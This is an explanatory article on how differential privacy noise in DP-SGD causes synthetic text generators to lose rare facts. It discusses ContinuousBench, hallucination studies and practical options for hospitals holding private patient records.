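Privacy noise reduces the utility of synthetic data, as does a generator's lack of domain knowledge. Specialised facts often appear in only a few records, so the noise that protects individual patients can also hide those facts.

### Signal and noise for one fact

A rough calculation shows how the number of records containing a fact matters. Suppose k records contain the fact, and a share f of each record's clipped gradient points in the direction that teaches it to the model. Each record has a chance q of entering a batch, so an average step adds f·q·k·C in that direction, where C is the clipping norm. After T steps, the total is f·q·k·C·T.

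The noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of σC at each step. Random noise partly cancels itself out, so after T steps it has grown only to σC√T. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

signal / noise = f·q·k·√T / σ

The table uses f = 0.01, q = 0.01, T = 1,000 and σ = 1. These values are only illustrative, and f in particular is a guess.

| Records containing the fact | Signal / noise | Chance that the noise outweighs the signal and pushes the model the wrong way |
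| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.003 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 49% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 600 | 1.9 | 3% |

When ε is small, it is roughly proportional to q√T/σ, so the ratio can also be written as

signal / noise ≈ f·k·ε / √(2 ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10^-6, this is f·k·ε/5.3. Halving ε therefore has the same effect as halving the number of records that contain the fact.

The calculation leaves out several effects. Notes word the same fact differently, so their gradients don't all point the same way. Noise in other directions can damage what the model has learned. Even an update in the right direction may be too small for the model to state the fact correctly. Only an experiment can show how many records a real model needs.

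### An invented world and fresh news

Liu and colleagues designed ContinuousBench to test whether private synthetic text can teach a model facts it could not already know. It has two corpora, and the main experiments used about 200,000 records from each.

One corpus describes 600 invented creatures like those in the Pokémon games. A program gave each creature a type, a height, fighting scores and other attributes. Gemini, Google's language model, then wrote articles about them in several styles, including encyclopaedia entries and field journals. For 480 of the creatures, about 200 articles on average support each answer. The other 120 have one article each, to check that private methods don't pass on facts from a single record.

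The other corpus is English-language news articles from September 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. Gemini wrote questions about them, such as who refereed a particular cricket match between India and Pakistan, and the researchers discarded the ones it could answer without the articles. To find each question's support count, they retrieved about 1,000 similar articles, gave them to a model one at a time, and counted how many led to the right answer. The count for the cricket question was 648. The main test uses the 560 questions with a support count of at least 200.

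The generator and the downstream model both start from open Gemma 3 models with one or four billion parameters, and in the main comparison they are the same size. A much stronger generator might give the downstream model information that did not come from the private records.

The table shows the share of questions that the four-billion-parameter model answered correctly. A generator trained with DP-SGD wrote the private copies.

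| Training text | Invented world | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no noise | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 2.9% | 19.6% |

(The paper's running text gives different figures for the private copies, such as 13.7% for the invented world at ε = 100. The table follows the paper's detailed results, which agree with the online summary by Liu and colleagues.)

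The noise-free copies kept 96% of the real records' improvement over the untrained model's score for the invented world and 91% for the news. The private copies kept 3% and 21% at ε = 100, a budget too loose to give any individual much protection, and 2% and 10% at ε = 10. On these tests, nearly all the loss came from making the generator private.

The few answers that survived in the invented world were mostly creature classifications, such as "Frost Geminon" for one called Boreling. A model can sometimes guess these from surface patterns. Scores for exact attributes such as height and speed mostly stayed close to zero.

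### Realistic text without the facts

The private copies of the invented world still looked much like the original. MAUVE fell only from 0.83 without noise to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers fell from 92.5% to 2.9%. Two separate samples of the real articles scored 0.87 against each other. A high MAUVE score therefore doesn't show that the copies kept the facts. For the news, MAUVE fell further, from 0.74 to 0.43.

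Liu and colleagues ran Private Evolution for ten rounds at ε = 10 with the one-billion-parameter model, and training on its output lowered the downstream model's accuracy. The downstream model correctly answered 0.2% of questions about the invented world, down from 1.0% before training, and about 9% of questions about the news, slightly below its starting point.

The generated articles show why. Private Evolution invented new creatures instead of describing the real ones, and one news article said that Taylor Swift was born in Wales. Voting could not add facts that were missing from every candidate. An instruction-tuned version of the model did no better.

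### Where the facts disappear

A private generator might learn rare facts but omit them from its output, or it might never learn them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues used DP-SGD to train the question-answering model on the real records instead of a synthetic copy.

| Privacy budget | Invented world, direct | Invented world, through a copy | News, direct | News, through a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
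| ε = 100 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| ε = 10 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 21.3% | 19.6% |

Direct training did hardly any better, so most of the facts were lost during private training, before any text was generated. Sampling more text or adjusting the temperature cannot recover facts the generator did not learn.

Too little exposure to the facts cannot explain the failure either. Ordinary training on the real records took 10,000 steps with batches of 32, or about 1.6 passes through the corpus. Private training took 3,000 steps with batches of up to 512, or as many as 7.7 passes. A fact found in 200 records could therefore appear about 1,500 times in private training, compared with 320 times in ordinary training, but the private model didn't learn it.

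### How many records a fact needs

The number of articles containing the answer varies widely across the news questions, so they show how performance changes as that number rises. The next table splits the questions into non-overlapping groups, with figures calculated from the published totals for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | Real articles | No noise | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
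| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 200 | 855 | 5% | 43% | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| 200–399 | 294 | 14% | 59% | 52% | 16% | 15% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 13% | 76% | 72% | 26% | 22% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16% | 92% | 85% | 37% | 20% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 17% | 89% | 94% | 63% | 41% |

The model learned almost nothing from the private copies about facts with fewer than 400 supporting articles. According to Liu and colleagues, training on these copies starts to beat no training at around 600 articles. These figures suggest a somewhat lower threshold for the larger model, but the gain becomes large only above 800 articles, where there are just 54 questions. The copy made without privacy noise also lost more of the facts with few supporting articles, so generating a copy has some of the same effect by itself.

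The number of supporting articles may not be the only reason for this pattern. Events that hundreds of newspapers cover may also be easier to guess or remember, and the untrained model did better on them too. The article counts are also lower limits, because the researchers checked only about 1,000 articles per question. Liu and colleagues report no results for a larger version of the invented world, which uses the same questions but has about 1,100 supporting articles for each answer. Testing it would separate the effect of support from the effect of fame.

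Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and controlled how often each fact appeared. They made 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

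This experiment used an old model and only five facts at each level of repetition, so a hospital could not use 60 as a threshold. But its result is consistent with ContinuousBench's finding that DP-SGD can miss facts far too common to identify anyone.

### False facts instead of missing ones

When privacy noise removes a fact about a drug, a privately trained generator writes the name of a wrong drug rather than leaving a blank, as a generator without knowledge of the field does.

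Ramesh and colleagues measured this by training GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 about AI products and related subjects, most of which were too recent to be in GPT-J's original training data. The trained model then wrote an article for each title, and a second model checked each article's claims against the real one.

| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
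| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| No noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training improved accuracy by only four or five percentage points, and privacy noise removed most of that gain. For the AI articles at ε = 8, the private model did no better than the original model. Human readers found a larger difference. Among articles that had scored well in the automatic check, they judged that the source supported 54% of the noise-free model's claims, compared with 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

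Noise made GPT-J less certain, spreading its probability over more possible next words. For text from its original training, their ranking stayed the same and accuracy barely changed. For new material, the ranking shifted, sometimes putting a wrong word ahead of the right one. Private fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve knowledge from public training but not new facts from the private corpus.

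The private models often had lower (better) perplexity than the noise-free one, even though they made more false claims. Perplexity and next-word accuracy mostly reflect ordinary words, so good scores for a private medical copy are weak evidence that its medical facts are right.

Training a model privately from the start causes a similar loss of factual accuracy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) introduced a one-billion-parameter Google model trained entirely with differential privacy, with a privacy budget of ε = 2. When Ramesh and colleagues had it write science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for a similar model trained without privacy. A 2019 version of GPT-2, which is too old to have been trained on the articles, scored 39.1%.

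### The clipping hypothesis

Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping in DP-SGD may harm facts more than style. The model assigns a low probability to a rare name or number, which produces a large gradient, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most.

Suppose a routine note has a gradient of length 1, and a note containing a surprising fact has a gradient of length 5, with a style component of 3 and a fact component of 4. Clipping to a norm of 1 leaves the routine note's gradient unchanged but shrinks the other note's components to 0.6 and 0.8. This cuts the fact's influence relative to the routine note by four-fifths. Clipping alone doesn't erase the fact, though, because the fact component still makes up the same share of its note's gradient.

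In *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025) argue that gradients from a rare category's examples still add up in proportion to their number after clipping, because clipping preserves each gradient's direction. They attribute much of the difficulty of learning rare categories to noise's effect on Adam, the usual method for updating language models.

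Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. If a rare category produces a gradient of 0.1 and a common one a gradient of 1, both lead to updates of about the same size. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 raises the typical size to about 10 for both, so the rare category's average update is a tenth as large as the common one's.

The researchers know how much noise they added, so they can subtract its expected contribution without weakening privacy. In a simple simulated task, Tang and colleagues found that this correction raised accuracy from about 1.5% to 9.5% for categories with eight examples, and from 36% to 47% for those with 128. Accuracy on the most common category fell from 93.0% to 87.5%. These scores were measured on the training examples, using a model far simpler than a language model.

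Training with clipping but no noise would test the hypothesis directly. Ramesh and colleagues seem to have done this in the GPT-2 experiment, because they kept the clipping norm fixed while changing the noise. With no noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. This suggests that noise is the main cause, at least for a small model and very simple sentences. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test on ContinuousBench.

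Making the fact a larger part of each gradient might also help. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) describes giving some tokens more weight before clipping, while keeping the noise and clipping norm the same. The method was designed to protect secrets, but a hospital could in principle use it to give extra weight to drugs and diagnoses from a public dictionary. In the illustrative formula, raising f from 0.01 to 0.05 would help as much as having five times as many records. None of the studies cited here tests whether this weighting preserves facts.

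### How widely the results apply

ContinuousBench tests an especially difficult kind of learning. An invented creature's speed is an arbitrary number that a model cannot infer from what it has already learned. A new medical finding is often easier to learn because it connects a familiar drug with a familiar symptom. The news questions are probably more like medical findings, and the private copies did better on them, though they still lost most of the value.

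Larger models might need fewer records for each fact, but the evidence so far is mixed. At ε = 100, the four-billion-parameter generator produced slightly more useful copies of the news than the one-billion-parameter generator did. Its copies of the invented world were less useful, and no combination of generator and downstream model got more than 9% of the answers right.

Larger batches might also help. Liu and colleagues used batches of up to 512 records, an eighth of the size Yue and colleagues used, so DP-SGD may be able to produce better results than these.

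Many uses of synthetic text don't depend on recalling facts. Liu and colleagues also tested private copies at ε = 10 on three common classification tasks:

| Task | No training | Private copy | Real records | Share of the gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.2% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 63% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 95.5% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 77% |
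| Scores for conference papers | 51.3% | 55.4% | 61.9% | 39% |

The first two shares are rough because the real records improved accuracy by only about three points, but all three are far above the 2% and 10% that private copies kept in the tests of factual knowledge at the same ε. A private copy can be useful for sorting documents even when it fails to teach a model the facts in them.

It is also unclear whether newer methods do better. The ContinuousBench home page invites researchers to test their own methods but shows no such results. Pang and colleagues judged the usefulness of Guided Diffusion (October 2026) by next-word accuracy and review scores. Neither measure shows whether new facts survived.

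### What a data holder can do

Before starting private training, a hospital should count how many patients' records contain each fact that the downstream model needs. It can list these facts and use a language model on its own machines to find the notes that contain each one. It should count patients rather than notes because staff often copy text from one note to the next. If the model will serve a small minority group, the hospital should do a separate count for facts specific to that group.

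These counts come from private records, so they need noise if they affect what the hospital publishes. Suppose the hospital counts each patient towards at most ten facts and uses ε = 1 for all the counts together. A standard method then has a typical error of about 14 patients per fact. That is accurate enough to tell 50 patients from 600, so the hospital can abandon the project early if most of its important facts apply to few patients.

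Pooling records from several institutions can raise the count, but the benefit depends on whether noise is added once or by each institution. Suppose ten hospitals each have 60 patients with a rare disease. If they add noise once to their combined gradients, the signal is ten times as strong as at one hospital and the noise is unchanged. If each hospital adds its own noise, the total noise grows by a factor of √10, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only about 3.2 times. To add noise only once, the hospitals need either a central body they all trust or a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined total.

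A single hospital can also include more years of records. This helps only if the new records contain the fact and come from different patients. Copying the old records strengthens the signal but increases each patient's influence by the same amount, which weakens the patient's protection. For the news questions in ContinuousBench, loosening the budget from ε = 10 to ε = 100 raised the score by only six points, so a looser budget probably won't make up for a shortage of records.

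Some facts don't need to come from private records. Medical textbooks already include migalastat as a treatment for Fabry disease, so a hospital can start with a model already trained on this fact or add public medical texts to its training data. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that private fine-tuning will leave such knowledge largely intact. The hospital can then use its privacy budget for information found only in its own records.

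When the hospital knows which question it wants to answer, a noisy count is usually much better than a synthetic corpus. At ε = 1, the hospital can count the patients who developed a cough on a certain drug with a typical error of 1.4, which is accurate enough to be useful for 200 patients and gives a rough answer even for eight. Differential privacy therefore doesn't have to remove facts with 200 supporting records. DP-SGD loses them because it fits everything in the notes at once, with noise on every parameter.

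The hospital could also have a public model write notes around a table of noisy counts, much as ACTG does. The notes could include local findings that the model would never have learned through DP-SGD. This works only for facts that someone thought to put in the table, and none of the studies cited here tests this method on ContinuousBench.
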